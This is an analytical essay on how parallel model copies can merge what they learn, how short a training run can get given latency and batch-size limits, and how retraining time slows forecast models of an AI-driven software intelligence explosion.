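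Jacob Cannell, another participant, pointed out that the brain learns quickly at a batch size of one and somehow avoids the problem of gradient noise. If so, a brain-like AI might gain little from having ten copies practice the same activity, but it could still gain from having them practice ten different ones, as the calculation shows. The brain's example shows that fast learning is possible without large batches, but it doesn't show that large batches would harm it.

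Byrnes had imagined a biologist who would reject merging because brains did not evolve to do it. Gwern replied that animals cannot copy themselves or average their brains, so evolution could not have favored merging however useful it was. Gwern is right, so the absence of merging in nature is hardly evidence against it, nor is it evidence in favor. An algorithm that never had to be mergeable might not be, and only experiments with artificial learners can show whether merging works. These learners have an advantage over people, since copies of a model start out identical.

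Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would help, but thought that some subjects have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before exponentiation, and both long before the most abstract mathematics. If the copies studied sufficiently different things and merged often enough, he expected 30 years of experience to fit into fewer than 30 serial years, but he did not know whether it would take 15, 5 or 2.

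### How copies can share what they learn

Developers have four main ways to combine learning from parallel copies.

| Method | What the copies share | How often | What the merged model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging gradients | Gradients | Every step | Nothing, compared with one model training on the combined batch |
| Local SGD and DiLoCo | Changes to their parameters | Every few dozen to few hundred steps | A little accuracy, more with many copies or long gaps |
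| Merging separately tuned models | Changes to their parameters | Usually once, at the end | Often much of what some specialists learned |
| Pooling attempts in reinforcement learning | Records of attempts and their rewards | Before each round of updates | Some efficiency when the pool is very large or out of date |

If Byrnes's ten copies averaged their gradients at every step, this would be ordinary data parallelism with a batch ten times as large, so the answer to his question would depend on the critical batch size. Merging becomes a separate problem only when the copies train for several steps without synchronizing.

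Local SGD lets them do so. Each worker takes a number of steps on its own data, and the workers then average their parameters and start again from the average. DiLoCo, a version for language models, treats the average change as if it were a gradient:

average change = average over workers of (worker's parameters − shared parameters)

new shared parameters = old shared parameters + outer learning rate × average change

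In practice, DiLoCo also adds momentum to the second line. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, point out that without momentum, the formula is the same one developers use to merge separately tuned models. DiLoCo merges many times, after short periods of separate training, while ordinary model merging happens once, after a long period.

Merging works less well when copies train apart for longer, because the loss is curved. After a single step of plain gradient descent from a shared starting point, each copy's change is its gradient times the learning rate, so averaging the changes is the same as averaging the gradients. Each copy then computes its next gradient at its own new position, without accounting for where the others have moved. *Model Merging* (2026) shows that the resulting error grows with the square of the learning rate and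 with the curvature of the loss. In its experiments, merging models that had trained until they stopped improving worked no better than merging models trained for one epoch.

### DiLoCo's losses

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism on equal amounts of text. DiLoCo's workers combined their changes every 30 steps. In the table, a negative difference in loss means that DiLoCo did better.

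| Parameters | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

More workers raised the loss at nearly every size, but less so in larger models. According to Charles and colleagues' scaling law for data parallelism, a model about 11% smaller, trained on 11% less text, would have a 1.1% higher loss. The table slightly understates how much splitting up the training raises the loss, because the outer momentum helps even a single worker. Compared with one DiLoCo worker, eight raised the loss of the 2.4-billion-parameter model by 1.5%. The increase in loss may also have stopped shrinking as models grew, since four workers raised it by 0.2% at 4 billion parameters and 0.3% at 10 billion,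 though the settings for those two models were forecast rather than found by a search.

The workers split each batch among themselves, so adding workers did not by itself reduce the number of serial steps. But according to Charles and colleagues' fitted law, the best total batch size roughly doubles from one worker to eight, which roughly halves the number of serial steps for the same text.

It is less clear how long the workers can train between merges. Charles and colleagues tried gaps of up to 300 steps and found that longer gaps did less harm in larger models. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports the opposite pattern: gaps of 1,000 steps hardly affected results at 160 million parameters but made them noticeably worse at 600 million and 1.5 billion. The smallest model trained on different text from the other two, so size may not explain the difference.

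Some of the loss comes from crude averaging. Horoi and colleagues replaced it with a method from model merging that makes the combined change equally strong in all the main directions of each parameter matrix. Their version, IsoLoCo, beat DiLoCo by more as they added workers, up to 128, but did not fully close the gap to data parallelism.

The workers don't have to run in sync. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a system in which a central program collects pieces of the model from whichever workers are ready and gives more weight to workers that have processed more text. Models trained this way did about as well on benchmarks as models trained the standard way. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent breakdowns, dividing the chips among eight independent workers raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40%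 to 80%.

DiLoCo is good evidence that copies can learn separately and then be merged with little loss in performance. But its workers all train on random samples of the same text, which makes merging easier than if each copy had learned about something different, such as trucks, baking or sandcastles.

### Merging specialists

When the copies learn different things, no single scaling factor suits all of their changes. If only one of ten copies has learned about trucks, averaging shrinks that change to a tenth of its size. Adding up the changes would keep it whole, but anything that all ten copies had learned would be counted ten times. Changes that work well alone can also interfere with one another when merged.

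Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, merged up to nine specialists in subjects such as algebra, chemistry and programming. Across 10,866 merged models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the average loss followed

loss = floor + A/(k + b)

where k is the number of specialists, and A and b are constants for a given model size. Six of the nine specialists gave about 90% of the total improvement, and the merged models came close to a model that had trained on all the subjects together. Larger models had lower floors. In Wang and colleagues' theory, the floor depends on the specialists' average change. More specialists reduce the random variation around that average, but they cannot restore what averaging has diluted.

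Merging worked much worse in other experiments. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged 25 randomly chosen groups of eight specialists. In two-thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its specialist's score, and only one group stayed within 10% of the specialists' scores on every task. Averaging eight language specialists with 14 billion parameters each lowered accuracy at judging whether a review was positive only from 97.1% to 95.1%, but lowered accuracy on a test of what pronouns refer to from 84.5% to 12.7%. The choice of tasks affected the results far more than the merging method. Conflicts between the specialists' internal representations predicted failure, but conflicts between their parameter changes hardly did.

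The difference between the two studies may come from the specialists' answer formats. Wang and colleagues' specialists all learned from worked solutions by the same model, while many language tests have their own answer formats. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, found support for this explanation in 39 pairs of specialists. Merging did the most damage to pairs that had learned contradictory conventions, such as one answering a two-way question with "yes" or "no" and the other with "1" or "2". It did much less damage to pairs that had merely trained longer on different tasks.

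Gilestro also ran the closest test so far of Byrnes's question. Three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model learned six skills in different orders, one per generation, while reviewing examples of the skills they had already learned. The skills included answering science questions and finding facts in a passage. The table gives average accuracy on all six skills after the sixth generation.

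| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model learns all the skills in turn | 0.80 |
| Three copies never merge | 0.80 |
| Each copy merges only if that improves its score | 0.79 |
| Each copy merges with its own earlier self every generation | 0.66 |
| Each copy merges with another copy every generation | 0.27 |

Optional merging helped at first, when each copy knew things the others did not: early accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.60 without merging. Compulsory merging did no harm for three generations, then caused the copies to collapse. Moving the conflicting conventions earlier or later in the curriculum did not change when they collapsed, so Gilestro could not say whether the cause was the length of training or the number of skills.

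The answer to Byrnes's question is no for this kind of merging. But the copies trained on an entire skill between merges, and each eventually trained on all six skills, so late merges could add little. The experiment does not rule out that merging every few dozen steps, as DiLoCo does, might work.

A developer can also avoid merging parameters. In another of Gilestro's experiments, on hard tasks, a model made by averaging three specialists scored 0.41, no better than the best specialist alone. Keeping all three and sending each question to the right one scored 0.50. This preserves what each copy learned but does not produce one model that can connect trucks with baking. A single model could instead replay the ten copies' recorded experiences in mixed batches. This resembles Gwern's suggestion that a central learner could benefit from the copies' observations even if their gradients were useless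 to it. Replay requires a second round of training, which can itself run in parallel.

### How many attempts can reinforcement learning pool?

In reinforcement learning for language models, copies of the model already attempt many problems at once, a program scores the attempts, and the model updates on all of them together. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics, updating it once per batch of attempts. They kept the hardware the same and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The table shows what it took to reach about 77% on problems from two years of a high-school competition.

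| Attempts per update | Updates | Total attempts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |

Larger batches cut the number of updates without requiring more attempts, up to 8,192 attempts per update. Beyond that size, the model needed 60% more attempts. These counts are approximate because Li and colleagues tested the model only at intervals. The learning rate also mattered, since doubling the batch size without changing the rate raised the number of attempts by 67%.

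Fifteen updates is a very short serial run, and a run of six might finish even sooner with enough extra chips. But each attempt also takes time, because the model writes its answer one token at a time and may need thousands of tokens.

The limit is lower when a developer makes several updates from each pool to generate fewer attempts. Later updates use attempts from an older version of the model. With eight updates per pool, *Two Clocks* estimates a critical size of about 9,000 attempts per pool at a low learning rate and 2,000 at a rate ten times as high. Starting with pools of 512 and switching to 4,096 or 8,192 after a quarter of the run worked nearly as well as the best constant size.

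Wei and colleagues also compared GRPO, which judges an attempt by how it scored relative to others at the same task, with PPO, which learns more from each attempt by training a second network, the critic, to estimate how well the attempt is going. The task was to carry out long series of computer commands. After 200 updates, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using about 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 attempts per update, the critic no longer gave an advantage.

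PPO, the more data-efficient method, could therefore use fewer parallel attempts without needing more updates of the model itself. Wei and colleagues first trained its critic for 250 updates on 16,000 attempts, but even counting those attempts, PPO used less than half as many as GRPO.

### Prerequisites

Byrnes's point about multiplication is about the material, so it would hold even if merging were perfect. Suppose a course has 60 one-hour lessons, five on each of 12 levels, and each lesson requires all those on the level below. The copies merge after each level, and each merge takes 15 minutes.

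| Copies | Study time | Total time with merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 hours | 60 hours |
| 2 | 36 hours | 39 hours |
| 5 | 12 hours | 15 hours |
| 10 | 12 hours | 15 hours |

In general, the time cannot be less than the larger of

total study time / number of copies

and

study time along the longest chain of prerequisites

The longest chain here takes 12 hours, so the speedup can't exceed 60/12, or five, and merging reduces it to four. Five of the ten copies would be idle.

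But if ten of those copies divided up the exercises in each lesson and pooled the results, they might finish the lesson in six minutes instead of an hour. With 50 copies, the 12 levels would then take 72 minutes of study and three hours of merging, for a speedup of about 14. Prerequisites fix the number of stages, but the length of each stage depends on how many serial updates it needs and how quickly the copies can merge.

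Nobody knows how many stages a human education has. If it had 1,000 and each took ten updates, the whole course would take 10,000 updates, about seven times the number estimated from Zhang and colleagues' law for one pass over a human-sized amount of text. For a very efficient learner, the need to learn prerequisites first could therefore set a higher minimum number of updates than that law does.

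The order in which a model learns things may matter less than it seems. Language models train on text in random order, with advanced mathematics next to children's stories, and still learn both. This could be wasteful, since a model may learn little from a proof it sees too early. Ordinary models have so much text that they can learn well despite the waste, and a model with little text can train on the proof again in a later epoch. Order would matter more for a learner that had to learn everything from one reading.

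### Exploration

Sometimes each step depends on what the learner discovered in the one before. For example, a lock might have six ten-digit dials and click whenever the next dial is right. One copy must hear each click before working on the next dial, and needs at most 60 tries. Ten copies can test all ten digits of a dial at once, so they can open the lock in six rounds.

Extra copies can guess ahead instead of waiting for results, but the number needed soon becomes impractical. A hundred copies can test every combination of two dials at once, so they open the lock in three rounds. A thousand can test three dials at a time and open it in two rounds, but opening it in one round takes a million. Guessing also cannot replace learning a prerequisite such as multiplication.

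This matters more when results often change what is worth trying next. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model reached its target about as well with 15 rounds of attempts as with 120, so it had little need to react to each batch of results before making more attempts. But it already had some grasp of the problems, and a program could check every answer immediately. A copy learning to bake might have to wait an hour for each cake. More ovens would let it try more recipes at once, but six rounds of baking would still take six hours.

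## How long a serial training run takes

The length of a serial training run depends on the number of steps and the time each step takes. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1.2 million steps in 72 days, or one step every 5.2 seconds. Each step took that long because it required a lot of arithmetic. More chips could have made the steps much shorter, but only up to a limit.

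### The shortest possible step

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one below it. The forward pass takes the batch up through the layers to produce predictions, and the backward pass computes the gradients layer by layer on the way back down. Engineers can divide the work within a layer among many chips, but the chips must exchange results before the next layer can start.

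Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, treat each layer as two large matrix multiplications. However many chips share a multiplication, it takes a fixed minimum time, or latency. They put this at 9 microseconds, about half of it for starting the calculation on a chip and the rest for communication. With two multiplications per layer in each direction,

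minimum time per step = 4 × number of layers × latency

For a model with 100 layers, the minimum is 3.6 milliseconds, about 1,400 times shorter than Llama 3's average step.

At that speed most chips would be waiting most of the time. To use many chips, developers often assign different layers to different chips, which is called pipeline parallelism. If a whole batch moved through a pipeline of 100 stages in one piece, 99 stages would be idle at any moment. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches, so that each stage can work on a different one. With P stages and m microbatches, a simple pipeline is idle for this share of the time:

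idle share = (P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

With 100 stages, the chips are idle half the time if there are 100 microbatches and 10% of the time if there are 900. A newer schedule fills the idle time with work postponed from the backward pass and needs only 199 microbatches. But each stage has to process those microbatches one after another, which triples the minimum step time to 10.8 milliseconds.

Moving data takes longer still. Cutting a matrix multiplication into smaller pieces reduces the arithmetic in each piece faster than it reduces the data the chip has to fetch and send, so below a certain size, the chip spends more time waiting for data than calculating. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas imply that the shortest efficient step for a 100-layer model is about an eighth of a second on servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each.

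| What sets the time | Time per step | Steps per day |
|---|---|---|
| Latency alone | 3.6 ms | 24 million |
| Latency, with all chips busy | 10.8 ms | 8 million |
| Data movement on H100 servers, with all chips busy | 0.12 s | 690,000 |
| Llama 3 405B's actual average | 5.2 s | 17,000 |

The first three figures depend on the hardware and the number of layers, but not on the batch size. A smaller batch keeps fewer chips busy but does not shorten the minimum time per step.

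These formulas are optimistic, since they assume that chips never fail and that communication overlaps perfectly with arithmetic. In Min's simulation of a model with 70 billion parameters, extra chips stopped helping at about 0.56 seconds per step, so half a second is a more realistic estimate of the shortest efficient step on H100s.

### The largest run that fits into three months

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a training run can get before these delays limit it. They measure size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. Their basic calculation assumes a three-month run, batches of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and 20 training tokens per parameter.

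Batches have to run in sequence, and so do the layers within each step. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion steps of 3.6 milliseconds each. At 4 million tokens per step, the model could process 8.8 × 10^15 tokens, which would suit a model with 440 trillion parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the run would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Under these assumptions, a larger run could not finish within three months, even with more chips.

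Efficiency falls much earlier. In a fuller simulation with H100s, it dropped below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once training runs reached about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Total computation grows with the square of model size, so to meet a fixed deadline, a developer must increase the number of chips at the same rate. The work available at any moment grows more slowly, so each chip gets a smaller share. The older A100 stayed above 80% until 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because the H100 had sped up arithmetic more than memory and network connections.

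Unlike the latency limit, this drop doesn't prevent a developer who is willing to waste computing power from finishing sooner by adding more chips.

Both limits are proportional to

(batch size × length of run / number of layers)²

Doubling the batch size or halving the number of layers would therefore allow a run four times as large. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that efficiency would start to fall at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, instead of 2 × 10^28, if the critical batch size grows as fast as Zhang and colleagues' law predicts. Under an even steeper law from DeepSeek, the fall would start at about 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

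Shallower models would help as much in principle, but researchers know less about how much they would reduce performance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had to infer current practice from the models in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, where depth grew as parameter count to the power 0.27. Epoch AI cites experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little harm, but this does not show that a model trained with half the layers from the start would learn as well.

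Better hardware could also help, because cutting latency to a tenth would raise the latency limit 100-fold. But since 2017, latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of chip performance.

Epoch AI's separate estimate of the latency limit is 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP. It allows nine months for training and starts from batches of 60 million tokens, but it assumes much longer delays than the earlier calculation, with about 110 microseconds per layer within a server and 400 between servers, compared with 36. It also assumes that larger models have more layers. The two estimates agree partly because these differences offset each other.

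### How close developers have come

Training runs are still well below both limits. The largest run in Epoch AI's published summary is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, according to New York Times figures cited in the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). That is about 1/20 of the point where efficiency should start to fall and 1/20,000 of the latency limit. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will reach the first limit in about two years, roughly a year later than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected in 2024.

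Some leading models are smaller. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including post-training, according to company statements discussed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter points out in a reply that the largest could still have used more.

So nobody has tested the predicted drop in efficiency. But developers have already used larger batches than the simulation assumed. For a run the size of Llama 3's, the simulation's baseline is about 9.5 million tokens per batch, while Llama 3's training ended with batches of 16 million. If batches in larger runs exceeded the baseline by the same ratio, both limits would be almost three times as high.

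### Two example runs

The table compares two hypothetical training runs for a 100-layer model with 400 billion parameters. The frontier run makes one pass over 10 trillion tokens at the critical batch size from Zhang and colleagues' law. The data-efficient run makes 1,000 passes over 200 million tokens in small batches. The 1,000 passes make this a deliberately difficult case, since Min's formulas suggest only 17 for a 1-billion-parameter model with this much data.

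| | Frontier run | Data-efficient run |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size (tokens) | 23 million | 230,000 |
| Steps | 440,000 | 870,000 |
| Chips needed for 5-second steps | 28,000 | 280 |
| Length with 5-second steps | 25 days | 50 days |
| Chips needed for half-second steps | 280,000 | 2,800 |
| Length with half-second steps | 2.5 days | 5 days |
| Length with latency alone | 26 minutes | 52 minutes |

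The chip counts are based on an assumed speed of about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each H100, which is what H100s reached in Llama 3's training run. The last row is a theoretical minimum that no developer could approach in practice.

If each step takes the same time in both runs, the data-efficient run takes twice as long as the frontier run. But it needs only a hundredth as many chips, and with 2,800 of them it would finish in five days. A company that could afford the frontier run could easily supply that many.

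The step count would have to be far higher for training to take years, as in Min's illustrative run of 340 million steps.

### When smaller steps make up for their number

As long as the chips stay busy, the time per step is

time per step = 6 × parameters × batch size / (number of chips × speed per chip)

If the batch size is cut to a hundredth, each step takes a hundredth of the time. One pass over the data needs a hundred times as many steps but takes the same total time. On 2,800 chips, the model in the example takes 50 seconds to process a batch of 23 million tokens and half a second to process one of 230,000. Small batches lengthen training only when a developer has more chips than a small batch can keep busy.

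Smaller models can also take faster steps because they need less arithmetic and usually have fewer layers. A model with 1 billion parameters would have about 24 layers by the rule from the Chinchilla models, which reduces the minimum step time set by latency to less than a millisecond. But a data-efficient learner might not be small. Gwern's proposal calls for more than 10 trillion parameters, and the same rule gives such a model about 280 layers.

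Once a step is as short as it can be, cutting the batch size further adds steps without shortening them. In the extreme case, a learner updates after every token, so a person's language input of about 270 million tokens would take 270 million steps. For a 100-layer model, one pass through that input would take 11 days at Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's latency, or about four months at Epoch AI's latency between servers. Both are much shorter than a childhood, provided that the model could learn this way.

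Such a run would use its chips poorly. A model with 400 billion parameters would need more than 130 H100s to read its parameters from memory twice in 3.6 milliseconds, but the arithmetic would keep fewer than two of them busy.

Large data centers would have the same problem on a bigger scale. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest data center in late 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs per month, and expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to complete over 225 per month by the end of 2027. The data-efficient run in the example would take less than an hour if it could use all of the 2025 data center's compute, but at half a second per step it would still take five days. Over 99% of the chips would be free for other work, such as training other ensemble members or trying different training recipes.

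Small steps also make it harder to spread a run over distant sites. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber and back. That delay hardly matters if a step takes five seconds, but it is almost three times the minimum step time of 3.6 milliseconds.

### How long companies train

Developers rarely publish how long their training runs take. GPT-4's training run is thought to have lasted about 100 days. Epoch AI estimates, based on 38 large language models released since 2020, that the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 each year. Longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018.

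If this trend has continued, the longest runs at the end of 2026 last seven or eight months, though many runs are probably shorter. The largest data center of late 2025 could complete 10^26 FLOP in about a week, so the Claude models trained with less compute than that did not need long runs to make up for a shortage of chips.

Companies have good reasons to stop a training run well before a year. A run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so it can overtake one already under way. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) estimated that this would keep runs below 14 or 15 months.

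A simple version of the argument supposes that a model has to be ready by a fixed date and that progress makes each day of training G times as productive every year. A run of T years has to start T years before the deadline, with the methods of that time, so what it achieves is proportional to

T / G^T

This is largest when T = 1/ln G. Epoch AI later estimated that algorithmic progress is a factor of 3 a year and that hardware for a given price improves by a factor of 1.35 a year, so G is about 4. The best length is therefore 8.6 months, matching Epoch AI's updated estimate. Runs of six or twelve months achieve about 94% as much, so a company loses little by finishing early.

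Epoch AI expects the trend in run lengths to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029.

Faster algorithmic progress would make long runs less attractive. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the best run length would fall to 4.6 months. Two recent results suggest that progress is speeding up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of held-out code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the company Magic matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about a fiftieth of the computation. A developer partway through a long run with an older recipe could do better by starting again with a newer one.

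New chips are a weaker reason to wait, because developers can add them during a run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. But adding chips does little to speed up a run with small batches once each step is as short as current chips allow. To go faster, its developer would have to wait for chips with lower latency or faster connections.

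A training run limited to 8.6 months could take about 4 million steps at Llama 3's pace, or 45 million at half a second per step. Both example runs would finish well within that limit.

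## Retraining time in models of an intelligence explosion

A training run of a few weeks is a minor delay when human researchers take many months to develop the methods for each new model. It could matter much more if AI systems did the research, because each generation would have to finish training before it could help design the next.

### The feedback loop

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider AI systems that can do all the work of AI research and development. These systems find better algorithms, which make the next systems more capable or reduce the compute needed to run them, and those systems find further improvements sooner. The stock of chips stays the same, so all the gains come from software.

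Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on which effect is stronger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to measure this:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Software efficiency is how much a developer can achieve with a given amount of computation. If software twice as good also doubles the research that AI systems can do on the same chips, the pace of progress is proportional to

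(software efficiency)^(1 − 1/r)

When r is above 1, progress accelerates, and its pace doubles with every r/(r − 1) doublings of software efficiency. When r is below 1, progress slows down.

| r | Software doublings before the pace doubles |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | never |
| 1.2 | 6 |
| 1.25 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 |

The research group Forethought estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that progress would accelerate with a probability of about 60%. Eth and Davidson estimate that r is between about 0.5 and 2 and that the chance of an explosion is between 30% and 60%, assuming the number of chips stays fixed and society does not intervene.

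Fixed hardware lowers r because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Past measurements may also overstate software progress. Some algorithms work much better in large training runs than in small ones, so part of their measured benefit came from the growth in computing power. Davidson thinks this bias is probably small, given how companies are likely to measure their progress.

The first part of the loop may already be under way. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically (reported in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that AI improvements produce more research labor than he had thought,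 but he still considers it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments will limit the speedup later.

### From five doublings to six

None of this accounts for training time. Davidson added it in a research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The note treats AI progress as a two-step cycle in which researchers improve the software, then train a new model with it. Doubling the pace of the cycle means halving the time each step takes.

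Davidson's best guess was that software efficiency has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. Those five doublings don't shorten training if the developer uses them all to make models more capable. The developer can then use a sixth doubling to halve training time, by training an equally good model with half the computation instead of a better one with the same amount.

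The pace of the whole cycle therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace requires about 20% more software progress. Retraining always adds one software doubling, so it matters most when acceleration would otherwise be fastest. For example, if research speed doubled after one software doubling, the pace of the whole cycle would double after two.

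In practice the two steps overlap, since researchers keep working while a model trains. Treating them as consecutive therefore exaggerates the delay somewhat.

### Davidson's spreadsheet models

The note also compares two simulations of an intelligence explosion. Both start when a developer has just used 10^29 FLOP over 100 days to train an AI that can fully automate AI research. At that point, software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. In the first simulation, every improvement takes effect immediately. In the second, half of the computing power goes to research and the other half to continuous retraining.

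The simulations run until software efficiency becomes infinite. Real progress would reach some limit first, but infinity is a convenient endpoint for comparing scenarios. The table shows how many months each scenario takes to reach it.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Without retraining | With retraining, 30-day first run | With retraining, 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
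| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | not listed | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining roughly triples the length of an intelligence explosion if the first run takes 100 days and doubles it if the first run takes 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion in less than 10 months is unlikely with 100-day runs, unless developers can make large gains without retraining.

Only part of this delay comes from waiting for models to train, because the second simulation also gives research half as much computing power. That alone would turn 5 months into 10. The difference between 10 months with a 30-day training run and 16 months with a 100-day run is better evidence of how much training time matters.

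In another respect, the second simulation is optimistic, because it assumes that new training adds to what the model has already learned and that each unit of computation adds more as the algorithms improve. A developer who had to train every model from scratch would lose that accumulated training each time.

The two methods give different estimates of the delay because they assume different starting points. In the two-step analysis, developers shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up, so runs are already short by the time AI does all the research. In the simulations, runs still take 100 days when software is improving ten times as fast. That starting point fits a sudden transition to full automation better than a gradual one.

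The recent speedup at Anthropic favors the gradual version, since it came before full automation. Developers also have good commercial reasons to shorten runs. A company whose software doubled in efficiency every month would do best with runs of about six weeks, by the previous section's rule for choosing run length. But frontier runs had been getting longer up to Epoch AI's last estimate, so developers may not have shortened theirs yet.

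### When less data does not mean proportionally less time

Davidson's sixth doubling is enough only if halving the computation halves the training time. The note adds in parentheses that retraining "could slow down an SIE [software intelligence explosion] much more" if developers cannot "parallelise training sufficiently". The critical batch size can be used to estimate how much more.

Suppose that software improvements reduce only the amount of data a model needs, that runs already use the critical batch size, and that each step is already as short as the hardware allows. By Zhang and colleagues' law, the number of steps is then proportional to D^0.53, where D is the amount of data. Halving the data cuts the number of steps by only 31%. To halve the number of steps, the developer has to cut the data by a factor of

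2^(1/0.53) = 3.7

which takes about 1.9 software doublings. Davidson's five doublings would become nearly seven instead of six. The next table repeats the calculation for the range of exponents in the laws that Schaipp compared.

| Training time is proportional to | Doublings needed to halve it | Total, starting from five | Total, starting from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| D^0.62 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
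| D^0.53 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| D^0.31 | 3.2 | 8.2 | 4.2 |

Progress would still accelerate, but more slowly. Eth and Davidson give an example in which training becomes 30 times as efficient, and the developer uses a factor of 3 to shorten the run and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. With the exponent of 0.53, cutting the run to a third of its length would use up a factor of 8, leaving less than 4 for the better model.

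Steps in today's frontier runs take much longer than the minimum, so they can still be shortened. At the critical batch size, halving the data also makes each batch 28% smaller. If the same chips can stay busy with the smaller batch, each step takes 28% less time, and the whole run takes half as long.

If the shortest efficient step is half a second, a developer with a 100-day run of five-second steps could halve the data about seven times before reaching that limit, and the run would then take about 18 hours. Davidson's assumption would therefore hold for most of the useful range if efficiency gains came as less data and the law held that far. If the gains came as less arithmetic per token, the number of steps would not change, and the run would reach the half-second limit at 10 days.

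A learner that trained in small batches from the start could reach the limit much earlier. The data-efficient run in the previous section reaches it with only 2,800 chips, and adding more would not shorten that run much below five days.

### If every run has a minimum length

A harder limit would apply if training always took some minimum number of steps, however good the algorithms became. Training runs would then have a minimum length for any fixed time per step.

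Eth and Davidson show why shrinking runs matter. If each run takes k times as long as the one before, where k is less than 1, the total time for any number of runs stays below

length of first run / (1 − k)

If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes k times as long as the one before, the total training time stays below 20 months if k is 0.9 and below 8 months if k is 0.75. If runs can't get shorter than some minimum length, the total has no such limit. For example, a hundred runs of at least five days each would take at least 500 days if they had to happen one after another.

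But an explosion might not need a hundred runs. Better models do more research while the next one trains, so each new model can be a larger improvement than the last. A simple simulation can show how much this helps. It assumes that r stays at 1.25, which corresponds to Davidson's five doublings, and that the first model would double software efficiency in a month. Each new model uses the best methods known when its training began and takes over the research as soon as it finishes training. The next run then starts immediately, and training and research do not compete for chips.

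| Length of every training run | Months until software is 1,000 times as efficient | Months until it is a million times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| No training time | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| 5 days | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| 1 month | 11 | 16 |
| 3 months | 18 | 30 |

Training runs of a fixed length rule out infinite progress in a finite time, but they don't prevent acceleration. With one-month runs, software efficiency doubles in the first month and rises about 4.5-fold in the sixteenth. Three-month runs lengthen an explosion from about five months to two and a half years, while five-day runs add less than three months.

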